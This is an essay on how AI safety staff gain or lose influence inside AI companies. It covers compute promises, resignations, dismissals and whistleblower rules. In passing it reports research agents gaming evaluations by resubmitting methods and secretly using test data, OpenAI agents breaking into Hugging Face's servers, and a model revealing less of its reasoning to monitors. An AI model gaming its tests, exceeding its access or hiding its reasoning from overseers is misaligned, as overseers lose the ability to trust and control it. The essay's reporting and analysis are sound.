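*A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) applied similar reasoning to departments. Hickson wrote in a short 1989 memoir, *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, that the work started from a textbook footnote about the French sociologist Michel Crozier. Crozier had studied French state tobacco factories where almost everything was predictable except when a machine would break down. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, and they had far more influence than their rank suggested. They protected that influence by keeping the repair instructions from everyone else.

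In the theory, a department gains power when it copes with uncertainty that would otherwise disrupt other departments, is central to the organisation's work, and is hard to replace. Uncertainty does not give a department power unless the department can deal with it. The maintenance workers were powerful because they could get the machines running again.

The researchers tested the theory on 28 departments in small breweries and packaging factories, and Hickson recalled clear results. Later support was more mixed. For *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power* (1990), Saunders questioned 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version of the theory.

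Model testers reduce a founder's uncertainty when they can establish what a model can do. If they report only that they can't rule out a danger, the founder remains about as uncertain as before. A safety framework can make even that conclusion affect decisions. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking, and it slowed the model's development. Without a rule that attached consequences to the threshold, an executive could have treated the same result as a reason to continue.

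A team's centrality depends on how many other departments its work affects and how soon the company would suffer if the team stopped working. Engineers who build safeguards for a launch are central by both measures, while an interpretability researcher could stop work for six months without any customer noticing. Her research may matter more in the long run, but that gives her little leverage in the short term.

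Few people know enough about both machine learning and biological weapons to test whether a model could help someone make such a weapon, so they should be hard to replace. Yet OpenAI changed the head of its Preparedness team several times and kept releasing models. Either it could manage without any particular leader, or the quality of the work fell in ways that outsiders couldn't see. A company can also rely less on a scarce expert by narrowing the question it needs her to answer.

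The theory treats the important uncertainties largely as given. Clegg argued in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power* that it was still open to an older criticism of such models, that they neglect how people use power inside organisations. This is a serious problem for applying the theory to a founder-led company. A founder who tells everyone that revenue is the main uncertainty raises the standing of the people who can bring in customers. If the founder instead says the main uncertainty is whether the next model can hack into a bank, the testers gain influence even though their expertise hasn't changed.

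### Risk managers who built their own tools

In *How do risk managers become influential?*, Hall, Mikes and Millo (2014) studied the risk managers of two UK-based banks over five years. They examined how the risk managers built relationships with decision-makers and how they adopted, used and reconfigured tools. A tool might be a regular report, a scoring system or a planning exercise. The researchers called this work with tools "toolmaking" and made it central to their explanation of how experts compete for managers' attention.

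The same three researchers described the banks in a 2013 Harvard Business Review article, "How Experts Gain Influence", calling them Saxon and Anglo. The two risk departments had the same influence on paper, but Saxon's risk managers took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside their own specialism. The researchers credited Saxon's success to finding new uses for risk expertise, building tools that spread it, learning from colleagues elsewhere in the bank, and explaining complicated results to managers in person.

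A good tool can affect a decision when its maker isn't in the room. A product manager who must fill in a risk score before asking for money has to think about the risk. But a tool that anyone can use also makes its maker easier to replace, which is presumably why Crozier's maintenance workers kept the instructions to themselves. The British study suggests that risk managers can do better by continuing to change a tool as the business changes, so that they remain necessary without having to keep their colleagues ignorant.

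A tool can even gain acceptance before people agree on what it measures. Mikes, in *Toolmaking in Risk Management*, followed two risk managers at Canadian organisations as they developed a "risk appetite radar", meant to make the organisation's core values count in its decisions. The radar gained acceptance there despite general confusion about what "risk appetite" meant. AI developers similarly use thresholds for dangerous capabilities without having agreed on what would make a model safe.

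Before OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, some testers felt that something was off. Their warning would have been harder to dismiss if they had had a score for flattery that product managers already trusted. But tools can also weaken such warnings. Good results on the automated tests gave the executives who approved the update a respectable reason to ignore the testers, who were right.

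Evidence from two banks can't establish how often toolmaking gives experts influence. Saxon's senior managers may have adopted the risk department's tools because they already respected the department, in which case the tools were more a sign of its influence than a cause of it.

### What responsible-AI staff told interviewers

Before developers had frontier safety teams, technology companies hired "responsible AI" or "AI ethics" staff, who mostly worked on problems such as bias and privacy. Researchers interviewed many of them between about 2018 and 2023. Few had the authority to stop a product, so the interviews are useful evidence of how staff influence decisions without it.

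Bogdana Rakova and colleagues published one of the larger studies of responsible-AI work in 2021, based on interviews with 26 practitioners at 19 organisations. Companies often acted only after outside pressure, such as bad publicity, and their usual performance measures gave employees little credit for this work. People who did it anyway relied heavily on their own initiative.

Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed about 25 technology workers for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). They called them "ethics entrepreneurs" because these workers had to win support for new practices instead of carrying out established ones. Product launches took priority over the workers' concerns. Their companies rewarded people for meeting numerical targets, and ethics was difficult to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they needed for this work. Raising a problem was therefore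 a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

The problem with reorganisations probably applies best to today's safety teams. An employee without formal authority has to know which engineer will take her call and which manager owes her a favour. She loses many of these connections when the company moves her team, even if her title and salary stay the same. By that reasoning, OpenAI's repeated reorganisations would have weakened its safety staff even if each one was sensible.

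Other findings apply less well today. In 2022, ethics workers usually had to persuade colleagues that their concerns were part of the company's business at all, whereas testers at OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026 have published frameworks that require their work. Testers' results, such as successful break-ins, are also easier to count than unfairness. The interviews also over-represent people willing to talk to researchers, who may be unusually frustrated or committed. Evidence about more recent staff consists mostly of individual accounts, such as the essay David Robinson published when he left OpenAI, and these come disproportionately from people who quit.

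### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's compute

AI safety researchers depend on their employer for computing capacity, or "compute", which the ethics workers seldom needed in large amounts. Training and testing models requires it, and the most advanced models exist only on the company's own machines. A researcher who can't get enough chips can't produce the results that would give her influence.

OpenAI seemed to deal with this problem in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the Superalignment team and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". That amount was a fixed share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and would not grow as the company acquired more. Many people instead took the promise to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI had. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, for instance, described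 it as 20% of the company's total compute.

The difference grows quickly. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of capacity when it made the promise, so the allotment was 20 units. Those 20 units would be 6.7% of the total once capacity tripled to 300, and 2.2% once it tripled again.

The wording also doesn't specify how to spread the allotment over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little at first and most at the end. The table compares the first two readings.

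| OpenAI's total capacity | Share if the team gets 20 units a year | Share if the team gets 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 20% | 5% |
| 300 units | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 900 units | 2.2% | 0.6% |

Growth on this scale is realistic. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that the company's capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, or roughly 9.5 times. (Capacity in use is not quite the same as compute "secured", which may include chips that a company has ordered but not received.)

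Some safety research needs a fixed amount of compute, because researchers can test many ideas on a small model. But other experiments have to run on the newest models and need more compute with each generation, so a shrinking share of compute matters more for them.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20%, even of the 2023 amount. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. Leadership routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team still published research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

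Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, who had led the team with Jan Leike, then stopped taking part in its work. The sources described him as the only member with enough political capital to argue successfully for compute. Another source said the trouble had begun well before November 2023. Leike complained publicly about the shortage when he resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

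The sources were anonymous and may have lost an ordinary budget dispute. Every research team wants more chips, and OpenAI was also trying to serve ChatGPT's users. But their account fits Leike's, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

In the summer of 2024, five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it would uphold the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). OpenAI added in its letter that the commitment had always covered safety work throughout the company rather than belonging to one team. The next day, Altman wrote of committing "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire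 company", in a post that NDTV reproduced.

The 2023 announcement supports part of this reply. In it, OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. A literal reader could therefore accept that the team never had a right to the full 20%. But OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and it described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate. Kwon and Altman had replaced that promise with a much broader one about safety, which can include a great deal of routine product work.

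The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the original promise. If its computing capacity is now at least nine times what it was in 2023, the entire allotment would take no more than about 2.2% of one year's capacity. The company doesn't appear to have published how much of the allotment it has used so far.

Emerson's theory helps explain why the promise was weak. Before the announcement, OpenAI's leaders wanted something from the team, since a generous commitment would attract researchers and reassure the public. The announcement gave them much of that benefit, but the team still needed its chips every quarter. A written schedule, with a named executive responsible for delivering it, would have given Leike something to enforce after Sutskever left.

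### What developers disclose about safety resources

Outsiders can't tell whether other teams have done better, because none of the five developers appears to publish regular figures for safety spending, staff or compute. Google DeepMind's safety researchers wrote in August 2024 that their team had grown by 39% the year before and by 37% so far that year. The team had therefore nearly doubled, but it could have grown from 10 people to 19 or from 100 to 190.

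Former employees sometimes supply missing staffing figures. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that its staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. OpenAI could answer that other employees also worked on safety, and both claims could be right because there is no agreed definition of safety work.

A single percentage for safety would have the same problem. Readers would learn more from how many of the safety team's compute requests the company refused, who refused them, and how long the team waited for the rest. The company would also find it harder to improve those figures by relabelling other work as safety work.

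### When AI does the safety research

The Superalignment team aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". If it had succeeded, much of its members' own work would have become easy to replace. By 2026 other researchers had achieved part of this goal. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. They described human researchers as the bottleneck in alignment work.

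Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a wider range of problems, consisting of ten known failures such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time, reading the literature, proposing training methods and sharing their results. To test each method, an agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the model on several safety tests. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could continue for up to 48 hours. The researchers hid one safety test from them to check whether improvements were real.

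The best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on the hidden tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while the people closed 20%.

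The people were at a disadvantage because they couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead may have been luck. But starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their performance, which suggests that they needed little guidance on problems like these. Excluding the chips they trained on, five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one person working eight hours at $150 an hour.

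Chen and colleagues did not study the influence of safety staff, so what follows is an inference. According to the theory of Hickson and his colleagues, staff whose main skill is improving a model's score on an existing test should lose power, because a founder can now get the same work elsewhere. Threatening to leave would also give them less leverage.

Staff who decide what to test should lose less influence. People chose the ten failures and the tests, and they had to prevent the agents from cheating. Monitoring found cheating in about 38 of 1,601 agent runs (2.4%). Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others secretly used test data. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the results.

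The value of human judgement is harder to establish. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. An AI model wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them. On the final test of 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and the others were close to chance. The estimate for human experts was 77%.

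The 77% figure, which seems to favour the human judges, covers only a selected set of cases. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they had talked in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept only the judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about. Choosing pairs of proposals with a large difference in score raised it further. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the test measures whether experts agree, and they might agree on the wrong proposal. The researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

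A founder could respond to these numbers by keeping experienced researchers, because no model matches them yet, or by deciding that experts who disagree so often don't deserve much deference. Safety staff would have a better case if they recorded their predictions and could later show how many had come true. That record would be a tool in the sense used by Hall and his colleagues, and hard for anyone else to copy.

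The most worrying possibility is that neither people nor AI models can judge the work well enough. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce a convincing safety case with serious errors that both miss, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. The company would then be confident in an unsafe model. Good human judges would be extremely valuable, but the founder might not realise it, because the reports would look fine. On Emerson's account, people gain power from what others want from them, so the judges would gain very little power from a need the founder didn't recognise.

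Automation also makes safety staff depend more on whoever allocates compute. A researcher who directs 50 agents can do far more than she could alone, but only while the company gives her the chips to run them. If Greg Brockman at OpenAI or Tom Brown at Anthropic cut a safety team's allocation in half, that could slow its work as much as dismissing staff would, and fewer people outside the team would notice.

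## Dissent, resignation and dismissal

A safety researcher who keeps losing arguments or computing time can keep objecting inside the company or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman studied how these two responses affect each other in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and his theory makes some awkward predictions about AI companies.

### Hirschman's theory

Hirschman used "exit" to mean leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere or an employee resigns. He used "voice" to mean any attempt to change an organisation rather than leave it, from a private conversation with a manager to a public protest. Loyalty is an attachment that leads people who could leave to stay longer and try voice first.

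He started from a puzzle about the Nigerian railways, which gave poor service even on long hauls of peanuts, although they had to compete with lorries. Competition did not force the managers to improve, because the government covered the railways' losses. The customers who switched to lorries were also the ones who cared most about good service and would have complained loudest, so easy exit weakened voice.

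Yet Hirschman also thought that voice works better when people can leave, because a manager has little reason to listen to someone who has to stay. Suppose that delaying a launch would cost a company $50 million and losing a certain researcher would cost it $200 million. A founder who cares only about money should delay the launch if he thinks she is more than 25% likely to resign over it. She can threaten to resign before every launch until she carries out the threat.

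A driver can escape a bad car by selling it, but a researcher who resigns over a dangerous model still has to live with the consequences if the company releases it. When an organisation can harm people outside it, Hirschman argued, the real choice is whether to object from inside or from outside. People may stay too long because they hope to prevent something worse. He drew on James Thomson's account of the Johnson administration, in which officials who doubted the Vietnam War became known as dissenters. Their colleagues knew in advance what they would say and could discount it. Colleagues could come to discount a safety team's objections in the same way.

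AI researchers can leave easily because several rivals want to hire them. Hirschman's theory therefore predicts many departures and few long internal fights, but it also predicts that threats to leave will be powerful when a large group makes them together. The best example is still from November 2023, when OpenAI's employees used such a threat to bring back Sam Altman rather than to make him more cautious.

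### The group that founded Anthropic

In December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. His sister Daniela, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and several others left around the same time. OpenAI wished their new project well and wrote that the group expected it to focus less on products and more on research.

Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he had left OpenAI over a disagreement about how to develop AI and whether he could trust the people leading the work, not because of the company's deal with Microsoft or because he opposed selling products. He said that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive and that it was better to leave with trusted colleagues and pursue your own. This is not a neutral account, since he was describing his own decision four years later as the head of a competitor.

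Amodei ran research and his sister ran safety and policy, so the group did not leave for lack of access. They had more voice than almost any safety employee has today, but they seem to have concluded that it could not change the founders' overall direction.

The Amodeis and their colleagues left OpenAI together, so they kept the working relationships that make a group influential. A researcher who resigns alone usually has to build new ones at the next employer. OpenAI lost a group of senior people who could disagree with Altman, and they were not there to take a side in the 2023 crisis, although the directors approached the Amodeis about a merger that weekend.

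The former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic continued to influence OpenAI after they left. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework three months later, but OpenAI may already have been working on it. There is better evidence from September 2026, when Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Altman publicly endorsed the idea and promised to do the same, according to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*.

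Anthropic became one of the competitors OpenAI had to race. It also made leaving OpenAI easier, because researchers unhappy about safety there could do similar work at a company with a reputation for caution, as Jan Leike did in 2024. By Hirschman's reasoning, each such move improves the rival's safety research but leaves OpenAI with fewer critics. Nobody has measured which effect matters more for the public.

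### The departures of 2024

By mid-May 2024, Transformer counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI. OpenAI had dismissed two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April over alleged leaks, although it was unclear at the time what they were supposed to have leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

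Leike gave the fullest reasons for leaving. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time and had finally "reached a breaking point". He wanted the company to spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models, and complained that his team had been short of computing capacity.

Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". In a longer response that Greg Brockman signed for them both, they admitted that they were not sure when they would reach their safety standard for more capable models. Axios reported both replies in *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

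An executive can agree with a critic without acting on the criticism. Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, suggested to Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety" and put more resources into safeguards. Kokotajlo said Altman claimed to agree, but very little changed. This is only Kokotajlo's side of a private conversation.

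The departures fit Hirschman's prediction that critics leave first. According to Transformer, four of the eight (Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo, Leike and Cullen O'Keefe) appear not to have signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Only about 25 employees had not signed, so roughly one in six of them were gone within six months. Judging whether that rate was unusual would require the rate for those who did sign.

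### Shares in exchange for silence

Employees who left OpenAI had a strong financial reason not to explain why they left. Under exit terms that Vox revealed in May 2024, they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a non-disparagement clause, a promise never to criticise the company. The clause barred them from mentioning that it existed. OpenAI could also exclude them from the share sales in which they turned equity into cash.

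Under OpenAI's exit papers, an unhappy researcher could go to a competitor and keep her money as long as she kept quiet. In Hirschman's terms, the papers made voice after exit very expensive while leaving exit itself cheap. The public and OpenAI's remaining staff would learn that she had resigned but not why.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. He told The New York Times that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he was prepared to lose all of it. His statements drew attention to the terms. Within about a week of the Vox report, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's earned equity and would not. Altman apologised, and the company released former employees from the non-disparagement clause, except where it had made the same promise in return.

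This is the clearest case of a departure changing company policy. OpenAI had used the terms for years but reversed them within days once reporters had the documents and current employees could see what would happen to their own shares. But the policy concerned staff contracts, not models, and the company gave up little by dropping it.

The reversal also affected Anthropic. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that some departing Anthropic employees had also signed non-disparagement agreements. He wrote that the company would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. Anthropic added a similar commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy that October.

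On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI (seven former, four current) and two from Google DeepMind (one former, one current). Kokotajlo said in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024) that several of the OpenAI employees stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation.

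In the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former employees of AI companies asked the companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors and regulators. They also asked companies to support open criticism, as long as employees protect trade secrets, and not to retaliate against people who go public after internal channels have failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial".

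Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to give up the rewards Congress had created for whistleblowers and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to the authorities. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had removed the non-disparagement terms, according to Engadget's *OpenAI whistleblowers call for SEC probe into NDAs*. The complainants still wanted the SEC to act, as a warning to other companies.

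### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned on 8 September 2026. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He had moved from OpenAI earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

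Coxon wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he complained that researchers see the dangers and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He thought no private company should make such a decision alone, though he didn't call the companies' safety work fake.

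MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger was strikingly outspoken for someone who stayed at the company, though he also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best.

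Amodei told CNN a few days later that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He described the resignation as a criticism of the whole industry and said that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company. Coxon did think Anthropic's efforts were sincere, but he also wrote in his message that "neither company is acting responsibly", which Amodei left out.

By 12 September Amodei had called for slower development of AI capabilities and promised access for outside evaluators. The timing and Coxon's more than 150 million views suggest that the resignation mattered, but he was not the only cause. Pressure had been building since July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies then signed an open letter calling for a slowdown, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment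 to safety*.

One of the signatories, Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, later counted 1,386 names and guessed that they made up 8 to 10% of the staff at the leading developers. The signatories appealed to the US government but did not threaten to resign. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign and got what they demanded.

Coxon left the AI industry altogether, so no rival gained from his departure. Nor did Anthropic lose a safety officer, since his job was to make models more capable. (Another Anthropic researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had resigned in February. He led safeguards research and wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most", but he gave no specific reason for going, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI safety head Mrinank Sharma quits, shares cryptic post*.)

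### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Wang and two colleagues, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, all of whom worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had led an influential paper on reading a model's "chain of thought", the notes it writes before it answers. Researchers use these notes to check whether a model is planning something it should not.

The outline of events is not in dispute. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked to see messages on their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. About a week later OpenAI called the three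 to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

The researchers say they followed the rules as they understood them, and that OpenAI punished them for their work on safety. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Someone at OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models' thinking. Balesni was told that he had talked too much to outside safety groups. He says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang was told that she had opened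 an executive's email. She says OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She also says she reported a sensitive message within minutes of opening it by mistake. All three deny giving confidential information to outsiders.

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that their views on safety played no part in their dismissal. It describes its investigation as thorough and says they violated policies more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem. In a note that The Indian Express (2026) reprinted, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that staff argue about safety every day, often in highly critical terms, and that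 managers forgive mistakes made in good faith. They said they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and had championed the three researchers' voices. They gave no details of the violations, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private and they did not think a public exchange would resolve anything.

The two sides disagree about what OpenAI had authorised, whether anyone leaked confidential information, and why the company chose dismissal over a warning. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

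Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out that the three researchers were given different reasons. OpenAI may have been looking for excuses, or an investigation into one leak may have turned up three separate violations, as a close search of almost anyone's phone and email might. The best evidence would be the rules on outside contacts in force in August and what happened to the other employees the investigators questioned. If some of them had also used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain why it treated them differently.

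Balesni said that part of him wished for a less sinister explanation, "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

Aschenbrenner's 2024 dismissal makes some observers more suspicious of OpenAI. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that he disputed the accusation of leaking information and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi finds it credible that OpenAI really dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board, but allows that the company may have had good reasons for the 2026 firings that it can't easily publish.

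OpenAI's remaining employees have to decide how to behave without knowing who is right. The company's denial cannot reassure them much, because a company that had retaliated would also deny it. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. He is a party to the dispute, and no independent survey of OpenAI's staff has tested the claim. In their open letter, the three asked OpenAI to set clear rules for how employees may work with outside safety groups. Such rules would help whichever account is true, because employees would no longer have to guess which conversations could get them fired.

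A director's interest in an employee's ideas does not necessarily protect the employee's job. Balesni had already spoken to a director and a senior executive about his proposal that companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. According to the letter, as quoted by Financial Express, he checked in with his reporting line throughout.

Even if the dismissals were fair, they removed three of the people most likely to object. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for a deliberate slowdown, and Balesni and Korbak were pressing the company on how well it could monitor its models. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, so the three may have influenced its public position more after they were dismissed than in their last months there. But nobody outside the company can yet tell whether its research plans changed.

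On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They sent him 11 sets of questions, including what the three had shared and with whom, and asked for answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Altman could decline to answer, but that will be harder from 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House and Senate and gain the power to issue subpoenas (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

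One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut its ties with METR. That has not happened so far, and in November OpenAI chose METR as one of four outside assessors. Another assessor, Apollo Research, can publish information from its discussions with employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An employee can therefore raise a concern with an assessor, but may need evidence before the public hears of it.

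### Objections that outsiders never hear about

Public resignations are a poor measure of how often dissent fails. An employee who persuades her manager to postpone a launch has no reason to post about it, and the company may not want anyone to know there was a problem. Suppose staff at two companies each raise 20 serious objections in a year, and 15 succeed at one company but only two at the other. If two people whose objections failed resign publicly at each company, outsiders will see the same number of resignations despite the difference in how often dissent succeeded.

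Failed objections also tend to stay hidden unless something goes wrong afterwards. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time, according to the Casar letter, which cites The New York Times. OpenAI later built better monitors and ran them on records of the incident, and the monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. The two employees seem to have been right about something important. If the agents had stayed within bounds that July, the employees' warning and the executives' dismissal of it would probably have remained private.

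Companies could correct this picture without naming anyone by publishing how many serious objections were raised, how many changed a decision, and how many of the objectors were still employed a year later. These figures would be far more informative than a list of resignations.

### Rules that protect employees who object

OpenAI and Anthropic both have written policies for employees who object. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train the most capable models. Its whistleblower provisions apply when an employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more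 than $1 billion in damage.

| Rule | Who receives a report | Who has protection | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's noncompliance and anti-retaliation policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), or directors if the report concerns the RSO | Staff who report possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously if they wish | Objections to decisions that the policy allows |
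| OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | Managers, the people and legal teams, or an anonymous hotline; staff may also go to government agencies | Employees who report in good faith | Giving confidential material to journalists or outside researchers without permission |
| California's Act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager over the employee, or a colleague responsible for such risks who can investigate or fix the problem | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Contractors, most other employees, and reports to journalists or outside evaluators |

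Anthropic's policy works best for complaints that someone broke its rules. An evaluator who finds that colleagues skipped a required test can report it, but the report normally goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a post that only founders are known to have held. The policy would not have covered Coxon's objection, because he thought the company was going too fast even while following its rules.

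OpenAI's policy covers a wider range of concerns, including suspected breaches of the law and of the company's own rules. Its weakness is that most of the people who handle reports work for the executives those reports may be about. Employees can go to a government agency without asking OpenAI first, which addresses one of the complaints made to the SEC in 2024. But they can't take confidential material to the press if OpenAI ignores them, so the policy doesn't include the broadest commitment requested in the "Right to Warn" letter.

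The Act gives employees access to a court outside the founder's control, which no company policy can do. It forbids contracts that prevent protected reports, so a company could no longer use its exit papers to stop a safety evaluator from going to the attorney general. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report. Every quarter, they must inform officers and directors about the reports, except those accused of wrongdoing in them. This is close to the anonymous process proposed in the 2024 letter, which would also have reached regulators.

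The limits on who is protected are harder to defend. A pretraining engineer may be the first to notice that a model is behaving strangely, but assessing risk is probably not her job. California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a suspected violation to the authorities or to her boss. It helps her less if she has seen something dangerous but legal.

If Korbak sued OpenAI under the Act and could show that his warnings about monitoring were protected reports, he would still have to prove that they more likely than not contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons, which is much harder than publishing a statement. It would probably have to produce the investigators' findings, which would settle much of the dispute.

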